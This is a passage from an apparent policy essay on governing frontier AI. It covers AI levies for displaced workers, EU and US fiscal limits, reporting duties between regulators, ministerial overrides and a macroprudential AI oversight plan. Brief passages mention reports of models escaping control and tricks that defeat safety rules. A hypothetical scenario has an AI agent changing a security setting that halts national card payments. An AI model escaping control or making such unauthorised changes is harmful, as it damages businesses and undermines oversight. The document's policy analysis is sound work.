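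Consumers' Research, a conservative campaign group, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax because the law set neither a rate nor a maximum. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that Congress may let an agency set a charge if the statute gives a clear policy and limits the agency's discretion. This statute required contributions to be "sufficient" for the programmes, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum. It also specified who had to pay, whom the money should help, and what kinds of service it could support. The private company's role was acceptable because it only advised the FCC, which made the decisions. In dissent, Justice Gorsuch objected that Congress had left the size of a tax to an agency.

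A law that told a federal body to charge AI developers "a fair amount to address economic disruption" would be on weak ground. To resemble the one that survived, it would need to specify:

1. which companies pay, for example those with more than $500 million of AI sales to American customers;
2. what counts as an AI sale;
3. who receives the money, and for what;
4. that the agency may collect no more than those payments cost;
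5. that the agency approves any estimate a contractor makes.

A maximum rate would be wise even though the Court did not require one. As people replaced long-distance calls with internet services, which mostly did not count towards the charge, the companies' taxable revenue shrank and the rate rose from about 6 per cent of that revenue in 2000 to about 36 per cent in 2025. An AI levy's base could shrink, and its rate rise, in the same way if customers moved to open-weight models. Ramzanali lists extending the Universal Service Fund to data centres among the 34 options, so the two levies may eventually share part of their base.

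The tax authority should collect the money because the AI regulator would otherwise have to audit the sales of the companies whose safety it judges.

### States and the federal government

American states can act before Congress does, and some already have. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the first state tax on the electricity that data centres use. Virginia kept its sales tax exemption for data centre equipment, though, because companies can build elsewhere. A state that taxes this electricity heavily may lose data centres without reducing how much AI its employers use.

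States are better at paying benefits than at financing them. State taxes on AI sales would depend on where the customer is, so developers would find them harder to escape by moving, and since 2018 the Supreme Court has let states make out-of-state sellers collect sales tax. But the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act forbids states from singling out electronic commerce for special taxes, and developers would probably use it to challenge a tax on tokens alone. Nearly every state must also balance its budget, so it would have to cut spending or raise taxes in a slump, when its residents most needed help.

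The federal government can borrow, and the midterm elections have made a federal tax more likely. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but they will lack the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The law firm Akin, in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), expects the first target to be tax breaks, which members of both parties dislike. Denying data centres the tax break for immediately writing off equipment would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, enough to support a million workers for about a year.

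Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax committee, also wants a federal tax on the gross receipts of data centres, with some of the money going to displaced workers. The tax would not depend on profit. The Cato Institute gives the example of a $1 billion data centre with $220 million of revenue and $33 million of profit. A 3 per cent tax would take $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit, and in Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80 per cent of profit, nothing would be left. A company could avoid the tax by building abroad and still serve American customers. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reported that Trump has threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that do so, but gave no details.

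### What the European Union can pay for

The division is sharper in the EU, which writes the rules for AI while its member states keep most powers over tax and almost all spending on welfare. The EU budget for 2026 is about €193 billion, or about 1 per cent of the member states' income. If 2 million Europeans lost their jobs to AI and each needed €15,000, the cost would be €30 billion, about a sixth of that budget.

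The European Commission has proposed an EU budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, or 1.26 per cent of the EU's gross national income. About €24 billion a year of that would repay earlier borrowing. The Commission also proposed a yearly charge on companies with a turnover above €100 million, which would raise nearly €7 billion a year for the budget as a whole. Every national government has to agree to the total, and every member state has to ratify a new source of EU revenue, so one country could block a European token tax.

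The EU broke its usual pattern during the pandemic. Under a scheme called SURE, it borrowed €98.4 billion and lent it to 19 governments to help pay workers whose employers had cut their hours. A second programme, NextGenerationEU, let it borrow up to €750 billion in 2018 prices, or more than €800 billion in today's money. Some of that money went to governments as grants, and the EU has until 2058 to repay the debt.

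SURE is the more useful precedent for a sudden shock. The Commission proposed it in April 2020, and the first money arrived in October. However, it provided loans that governments had to repay, and it protected jobs that were expected to return, so it would have done little for the Lyon clerk, whose job will not return. NextGenerationEU needed the approval of every member state, and in 2022 Germany's Constitutional Court accepted it partly because the borrowing was limited in time and tied to the pandemic. A government seeking similar borrowing to deal with a slow decline in office work would have a weaker case.

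These exceptions show that Majone's model of the regulatory state no longer covers everything the EU does, but it still predicts that national authorities will pay the clerk's benefit. In *Beyond the Regulatory Polity?* (2014), the political scientists Philipp Genschel and Markus Jachtenfuchs argue that the EU has moved far beyond market rules into what they call core state powers (public money, administration, and the police and armed forces). It has done so mainly by regulating how national governments use these powers, for example by limiting their deficits, rather than by building its own. The pandemic borrowing went further, since the EU raised the money itself, but national authorities still spent it and paid the workers.

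### Countries that lose jobs but host no developer

Call centres and similar businesses in the Philippines employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, many of them serving American customers. If a bank in Ohio replaces its agents in Manila with an AI model, the developer earns its profits and makes the sale in the United States, so any tax on either goes to the US federal government.

Irwin and colleagues argue that collecting a token tax where customers use AI would help countries that have no developers or data centres. The Philippines would receive revenue when a company in Manila buys AI, but not when the bank in Ohio does. It already charges 12 per cent VAT on digital services from foreign companies, which business customers can usually reclaim. If Filipino households spent $500 million a year on AI, this VAT would raise $60 million. Paying 500,000 former call-centre workers half of a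 $500 monthly wage for a year would cost $1.5 billion.

Some governments have tried to claim a share of foreign technology companies' income directly through digital services taxes, which the United States treats as discrimination. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Countries are negotiating a United Nations convention on tax cooperation, which they hope to finish in 2027, but the United States has walked out.

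That leaves voluntary sharing. Claire Dennis and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to the finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Most official proposals concern the first two. The UN Secretary-General has called for a fund of about $3 billion to help poorer countries build their own AI skills and computing capacity. The example from the Philippines would use half of that fund on one industry in one country, and a data centre in Manila would not employ the former call-centre workers.

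Private pledges, like national plans, tend to benefit people in the country where they are made. Elon Musk has pledged a share of SpaceX to "every kid in America", a pledge The National valued at about $10.7 billion, and the Sanders and Bores plans would pay Americans. A treaty that gave a fixed part of each country's AI tax to places that had lost export jobs would reach the workers in Manila, but no government that hosts a frontier developer has offered one. Until one does, countries like the Philippines will have to rely on their own taxes and on loans from institutions such as the International Monetary Fund.

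## Connecting the regulator with the other bodies

The law that divides the work among these bodies also has to specify who tells whom, and by when. A treasury may have enough money for every displaced worker but not learn in time who needs it, and a bank supervisor may hear about a failed AI agent before the AI regulator does.

### Who sends what, and by when

The table lists proposed duties that would cover the harms discussed so far. Few of these duties exist in law yet, so most of the deadlines are suggestions.

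| Information | Sender | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Developer, or the company using the AI system | AI regulator, which alerts the supervisor of the affected industry | 24 hours for the first notice, one more for the alert |
| Which essential services depend on which model | Supervisors of banks, power companies and hospitals | AI regulator and central bank | Every six months |
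| Use of AI by industry and task | Developers, through the AI regulator | Statistical office, employment ministry, central bank | Every quarter |
| A new ability that could replace many workers | AI regulator | Employment ministry | As soon as tests confirm it |
| Planned large layoffs | Employers | Employment ministry, which sends totals to the central bank | 60 days before the layoffs; totals every month |
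| Expected effect of a rule on jobs and prices | AI regulator | Finance and employment ministries, central bank | Before public consultation, or a week after an emergency order |
| Injuries and claims | Insurers and compensation fund | AI regulator | Every quarter |
| Finding that a developer broke a rule | AI regulator | Courts, insurers and compensation fund | 30 days after the decision |

Existing European reporting deadlines are not well coordinated. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires a bank or payments company to report a major computer failure to its financial supervisor within 24 hours of discovering it. A developer that follows the Code of Practice has two days to tell the AI Office about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The supervisor could therefore know about a failed AI agent a day before the AI Office does, unless the law requires it to pass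 the report on.

Layoff notices also don't cover small job cuts. EU law already makes employers notify a public authority of large redundancies, which normally cannot take effect until 30 days after the notice. An insurer that replaces five clerks with AI sends no notice, so the employment ministry also needs the developers' data on AI use.

A register of frontier models would give the regulator much of the information it has to pass on to other public bodies. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that developers disclose each advanced model's size, training data, test results and known risks to the government before they sell it. The disclosures would stay confidential, so a statute would have to let the regulator share summaries of them. Business customers would have to check that a model is on the register, and the government could stop its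 use by suspending the registration.

Officials can estimate a rule's effect on prices with simple arithmetic. Suppose a testing rule raises the price of AI services by 20 per cent, and businesses spend 0.5 per cent of national income on them. If businesses pass on the whole cost, overall prices rise by about 0.1 per cent, which a central bank would barely notice. If they spend 3 per cent instead, prices rise by 0.6 per cent, and the central bank needs to know before it sets interest rates. The law could require a full estimate only when a rule might raise prices by more than 0.1 per cent or affect more than 10,000 jobs.

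### A lead ministry, a council or a trigger

Sending information does not ensure that anyone acts on it. A government can put one ministry in charge, set up a council of agencies, or write the response into law so that it starts automatically.

Britain names a lead ministry in advance for each type of emergency, and the Treasury leads when the financial system fails. This allows a fast response, and parliament knows which minister to question afterwards. But every ministry has its own interests. A technology ministry that wants to attract AI companies may play down a dangerous model, and an employment ministry may want to keep a safe one off the market. A lead ministry also cannot give orders to an independent central bank.

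A council suits dangers that build up slowly across several fields. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes one such danger, in which investment in AI grows faster than the productivity gains that should pay for it. The bank supervisor knows about the loans, the AI regulator knows what the models can do, and the statistical office measures productivity. A council of these bodies might notice the mismatch earlier than any of them would alone.

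The record of the American Financial Stability Oversight Council is less encouraging. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, with ten voting members. In 2013 and 2014 it put four large financial companies that were not banks under the Federal Reserve's supervision. One of them, the insurer MetLife, sued and won in 2016, partly because the council had not considered what the decision would cost the company. By the end of 2018 the council had released the other three. It changed its method for choosing companies in 2023, and in 2026 it proposed reversing part of that change. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites this as evidence that even well-established councils follow political cycles. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could also dismiss most members of an American AI council, so they might be slow to contradict one another.

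A trigger can start support without a meeting. American unemployment insurance, for example, uses one to add weeks of benefit when a state's job market worsens. In its basic form, the share of insured workers claiming benefits must reach 5 per cent and be at least 20 per cent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. If the rate rises from 4 to 6 per cent, the extra weeks start. If it then stays at 6 per cent for two years, they stop because the rate is no higher than in the previous two years, even though just as many people are out of work. This happened after the 2008 crisis, and in December 2010 Congress had to let states compare the rate with an earlier year.

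Triggers can also take effect too soon. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households whenever the unemployment rate, averaged over three months, rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year. The rate crossed that threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. A false alarm wastes some money if it triggers a benefit, but it could do much more harm if it takes AI models off the market.

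Bank regulators have found a compromise between a binding rule and full discretion. Under an international standard, they are expected to compare lending with the size of the economy and to consider requiring banks to hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. The comparison does not bind them, but they must refer to it when they publicly explain their decision.

An AI law should use all three methods. Triggers work best for benefits and reports, where delay does more damage than an occasional mistake. The law should also name a lead ministry for each kind of emergency, so that somebody is in charge. A council can meet every quarter to look for dangers that develop slowly and publish its warnings, but it should not be able to vote to return a dangerous model to the market.

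### Overriding the regulator openly

A regulator's decision can be right within its own field but do serious harm outside it. For example, recalling an AI model might close a thousand small companies that rely on it. Majone wants elected politicians to settle such conflicts openly, through a procedure that makes overriding the regulator neither too easy nor too difficult. An agency that a minister can easily override is not really independent, and nobody will trust its promises, but if an override is almost impossible, voters have no way to correct a decision that harms them.

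Central banks differ in how much they must answer to elected politicians. A majority in parliament could change the law that gave Germany's Bundesbank its independence, so the bank could not ignore elected politicians for long. In 1990 Chancellor Helmut Kohl imposed an immediate currency union with East Germany over the objections of the bank's president. The bank then raised interest rates, which hurt other European economies too. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty that every member state would have to agree to change, and Majone considers its accountability inadequate.

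Majone's model is the German procedure for mergers. If the Federal Cartel Office bans a merger because it would harm competition, the companies can challenge the finding in court, or they can accept it and ask the economics minister to allow the merger because of wider benefits to the economy or an overriding public interest. An independent panel, the Monopolies Commission, gives an opinion before the minister decides. Since June 2017, a minister who departs from that opinion has had to explain why (Budzinski and Stöhr, 2018). *Die Ministererlaubnis als Element der deutschen Wettbewerbsordnung*, the same paper, counts 22 cases up to July 2018, or about one every two years since the first in 1974, so Majone was right that the procedure would keep overrides rare.

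In 2002 the German government let the energy company E.ON take over Ruhrgas, Germany's largest gas importer, to make the country's energy supply more secure. The Monopolies Commission had found no sign that gas supplies were at risk and had argued for a wider range of suppliers. Russia's share of German gas imports, which was already growing, rose from about 40 per cent in 2000 to 55 per cent in 2020. *Energieversorgungssicherheit als Gemeinwohl* (Budzinski and Stöhr, 2023) calls the decision a mistake in hindsight. The minister, Werner Müller, had stepped aside because he used to work for E.ON's predecessor, so his deputy, Alfred Tacke, decided the case. By 2004 Tacke had joined an energy company whose supervisory board Müller chaired. This gave the public good reason to suspect a bargain, though it does not prove there was one.

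In a later case, Edeka, Germany's largest grocer, wanted to buy Kaiser's Tengelmann, a struggling supermarket chain. According to the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung, a political foundation, the minister Sigmar Gabriel approved the purchase to save 16,000 jobs, although the Monopolies Commission had advised against approving it under any conditions. One of the commission's reasons, according to a parliamentary question published by kleineAnfragen, was that other buyers were interested in many of the shops. In 2016 a court in Düsseldorf suspended the approval because it doubted Gabriel's impartiality, and the sale went ahead only after a rival dropped its case.

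In 2019 another minister approved a joint venture between two engineering companies, Miba and Zollern, against the commission's advice. *Umstände der Ministererlaubnis im Verfahren Miba/Zollern*, a question from members of the Bundestag, records that he cited the environment and the shift to renewable energy. Budzinski and Stöhr reviewed all the cases and found very few in which the merger produced the promised public benefit.

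A government can also avoid the override procedure by having the law changed. The Cartel Office banned a merger between the university hospitals of Heidelberg and Mannheim in 2024. Parliament then added a hospital exemption to the competition act, with a state ministry deciding on applications. Gesundheitsindustrie BW (2025) reported in January that Heidelberg had applied, and by December 2025 Heidelberg was taking over nearly 90 per cent of Mannheim's shares, according to Universitätsklinikum Heidelberg (2025). Changing the law is at least as democratic as a minister's override, but it leaves out the independent panel.

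Budzinski and Stöhr would allow an override only for an overriding public interest, make the companies prove that weaker competition serves that interest better, and have a court decide. Courts are harder to lobby than ministers, but Majone argues that judges should not choose between jobs and competition either. A court could check the companies' evidence and leave the choice to the minister. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), a bill that the German government proposed in August, would take the smaller step of removing a limit, in force since 2017, that lets outsiders challenge an override only if it violates their own rights.

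An AI law could copy the German procedure and add protections. An independent panel would first publish its view of the danger and the economic cost. The minister would then decide in writing whether to override the regulator, and competitors, unions and consumer groups could appeal. An override would lapse after six months unless parliament renewed it, and nobody who worked on the decision could join the company for two years. Ministers should have no power to override a decision about a model that could help cause mass deaths.

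This procedure needs a regulator that is separate from the politicians. In the EU, the Commission both supervises the developers and is responsible for the economic consequences, so it can weigh one against the other before outsiders see a decision. In the United States, a president can now dismiss the regulator's leaders, which takes less effort than any formal override and leaves less of a record.

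### Mehta's plan to borrow from bank regulation

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators supplemented their rules for single banks with rules about dangers that build up across many banks at once. Mehta argues that AI governance still deals mostly with single models, and proposes a system with three main parts.

In the early warning part, people such as developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators report dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and failures of safety training. A government coordinator ranks the reports and sends them to working groups that have prepared responses in advance. The coordinator also looks for patterns that no developer could detect alone, such as a trick that defeats the safety rules of two companies' models. In the United States, Mehta would have the Commerce Department's export control bureau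 receive the reports and CAISI evaluate them. Neither can force a developer to report, so the system would begin as a voluntary trial.

The safety buffers resemble the capital that banks hold against losses. Riskier AI systems would need more testing, more outside audits, tighter isolation from networks or slower deployment. Mehta proposes three measures for deciding how large the buffers should be.

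- Effective compute-at-risk multiplies the computing power used to train a model by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and its reach. A model trained with 100 units, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, scores 40. If the developer seals it off and its reach falls to 0.05, it scores 4. A minimum value for reach would keep a powerful model from ever counting as harmless.
- Cumulative red-team hours add up the time that experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and deeper access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by independent testers who can only use the model as a customer would count as 200. If they had full access to its internals, 300 hours would count as 300.
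- The alignment robustness score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1.

The third part is a list of systemically important developers, whose failure would harm many others. Like the largest banks, they would face stricter rules, however risky any particular model is. Requirements for all frontier developers would also tighten when AI abilities advance unusually fast and relax when progress slows.

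Mehta acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that these measures work, and expects developers to game them, as banks did. Regulators now prevent a bank from using its own risk model to reduce its capital requirements below 72.5 per cent of the standard figure. Mehta would similarly give evaluators standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach. The comparison with banks is limited in another way, because a central bank can lend to a failing bank, but no institution could do anything equivalent once a dangerous AI system had spread.

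The plan covers only the AI systems that developers use internally, for research, testing and production, though Mehta suggests extending it to products later. It does not cover jobs or compensation. Within a wider arrangement, it could supply the AI regulator with incident reports and a basis for deciding when to tighten its rules. The employment ministry and the compensation fund would need their own sources of information.

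### Four days without card payments

Suppose a French payments company uses an AI agent bought from a frontier developer to maintain the software that approves card purchases. One Thursday in December the agent changes a security setting, and shops across the country cannot take cards until Monday. Suppose also that France has the compulsory insurance and compensation fund described earlier, and that the fund covers small businesses as well as injured people.

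| Body | First hours | Following weeks | Following months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulator | Finds other users of the agent and limits what it may do | Tests the corrected agent and publishes the cause | Changes the rules for agents in essential services |
| Central bank | Keeps bank transfers running, supplies cash and lends to banks that run short | Collects the loans and checks for lasting damage | Makes payments companies prove that their backups work |
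| Insurers | Ask customers to keep records | Pay part of the clear claims | Settle the rest and recover money from the company at fault |
| Compensation fund | Opens a register of losses | Pays advances to small shops | Decides the final amounts and sues the company at fault |
| Treasury | Leads the government's response | Lets shops pay their taxes later | Reports the cost to parliament |

The payments company reports first to the financial supervisor, which passes the report to the AI Office. The AI Office then has to decide how much of the agent's activity to suspend. Hospitals may use the same agent to order medicines, and suspending it everywhere could leave them without supplies. If supervisors have already reported which services depend on the agent, the AI Office can immediately stop it from changing payment software and let hospitals keep using it, with a person approving each order.

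Shops need another way to take payment. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send transfers that arrive within ten seconds, and the central banks run one of the systems that settle them. Many customers would use these transfers or cash. The central bank can lend to a sound bank that has to pay shops before the card payments arrive, but it cannot lend to the shops. It also has no reason to cut interest rates, as the following figures show.

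If people normally spend €2 billion a day by card, the failure affects €8 billion of purchases. Suppose customers pay for half of them another way, postpone 30 per cent, and never make the remaining 20 per cent. Shops then lose €1.6 billion of sales, about 0.05 per cent of a year's output in France. They do not have to replace goods they never sold, so at a 30 per cent margin they lose €480 million. Spoiled food and extra staff might add €120 million, for a total of €600 million.

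Insurance would probably cover little of this at first. Policies against lost business often exclude the first hours of a failure, and some exclude failures at a supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud failures, estimated that the crash cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10 to 20 per cent of the loss.

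If 20 per cent of the €600 million loss were insured, the shops' insurers would pay €120 million, leaving €480 million uninsured. Companies cannot claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, so the shops would have to sue one by one or turn to the fund. The law could make the fund's advances start automatically once an essential service has been down for 24 hours. If a court holds the developer responsible months later, the fund and the insurers could claim the full €600 million from it. A compulsory insurance policy would cover €500 million, and the developer would pay the remaining €100 million. If the developer is bankrupt, the industry pool would have to pay instead.

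A viable shop can go bankrupt in the meantime because it has no cash to pay suppliers. The treasury can help within days by postponing taxes. If 200,000 shops each pay €5,000 of VAT three months late, together they keep €1 billion for those months. If the government borrows at 3 per cent, the delay costs it about €7.5 million in interest. Where shops send staff home, France's short-time work scheme can pay part of the staff's wages.

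In the following quarter, the council of agencies should ask whether every large payments company now relies on the same two or three AI agents. Mehta's system in its present form would not have caught this case, because the developer sold the agent instead of using it internally.

### How the division of work fails

Several things can go wrong even if every body has done its own job. Each gives some warning.

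- Nobody is responsible for a harm. In the payments example, a fund limited to injured people would have left the shops with nothing. The sign is a complaint that goes from office to office, with each reply naming another office.
- Politicians draw the regulator into social policy. Its decisions about dangerous models start to mention jobs or share prices, or it delays a product without being able to name the safety question it is trying to answer.
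- The fund becomes an excuse for weak rules. It pays for the same kind of injury year after year while the regulator leaves the safety standard unchanged. Quarterly claims reports would make this easy to spot.
- Payments arrive too late. The number of days between a loss and the first payment is the best measure, and the fund should publish it. Emergency relief bills in parliament are another sign, because they mean the permanent scheme has not reached people.
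- Developers capture the regulator. Officials leave for jobs with the companies they supervised, the regulator relies on developers' own tests, or large developers welcome a rule that small ones cannot afford. Mehta's remedies include waiting periods before officials can take such jobs, public records of private meetings, and enough technical staff to check what developers claim.

Mehta also warns of the opposite danger, that a government may use safety reports to spy on developers or punish those it dislikes. One sign of this would be incident data turning up in a tax or immigration case. The law should limit what officials may use the reports for, and should expire unless the legislature renews it.

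### A test for a complete arrangement

A legislator can check a country's arrangement by choosing a harm and asking five questions about it.

1. Which body has to act first, and does the law give it the power to do so?
2. Who will tell that body, and by when?
3. Where will the money for those who lose come from, and can the first payment go out within a month?
4. If the body's decision does great damage outside its field, who can overrule it, and by what public procedure?
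5. Who has to tell parliament if the arrangement is not working?

The arrangement is complete if every question has a definite answer for three different harms: a model that helps people make a pathogen, a four-day failure of card payments, and the loss of 10,000 clerks' jobs. As of December 2026, France's arrangement would be incomplete. The AI Office can have the dangerous model recalled, but no separate body could openly overrule it. If card payments failed, the central bank could keep money moving, but no fund exists to compensate the shops. The unemployment system would pay the clerks, but no public body has to report to parliament how many of them lost their jobs to AI.
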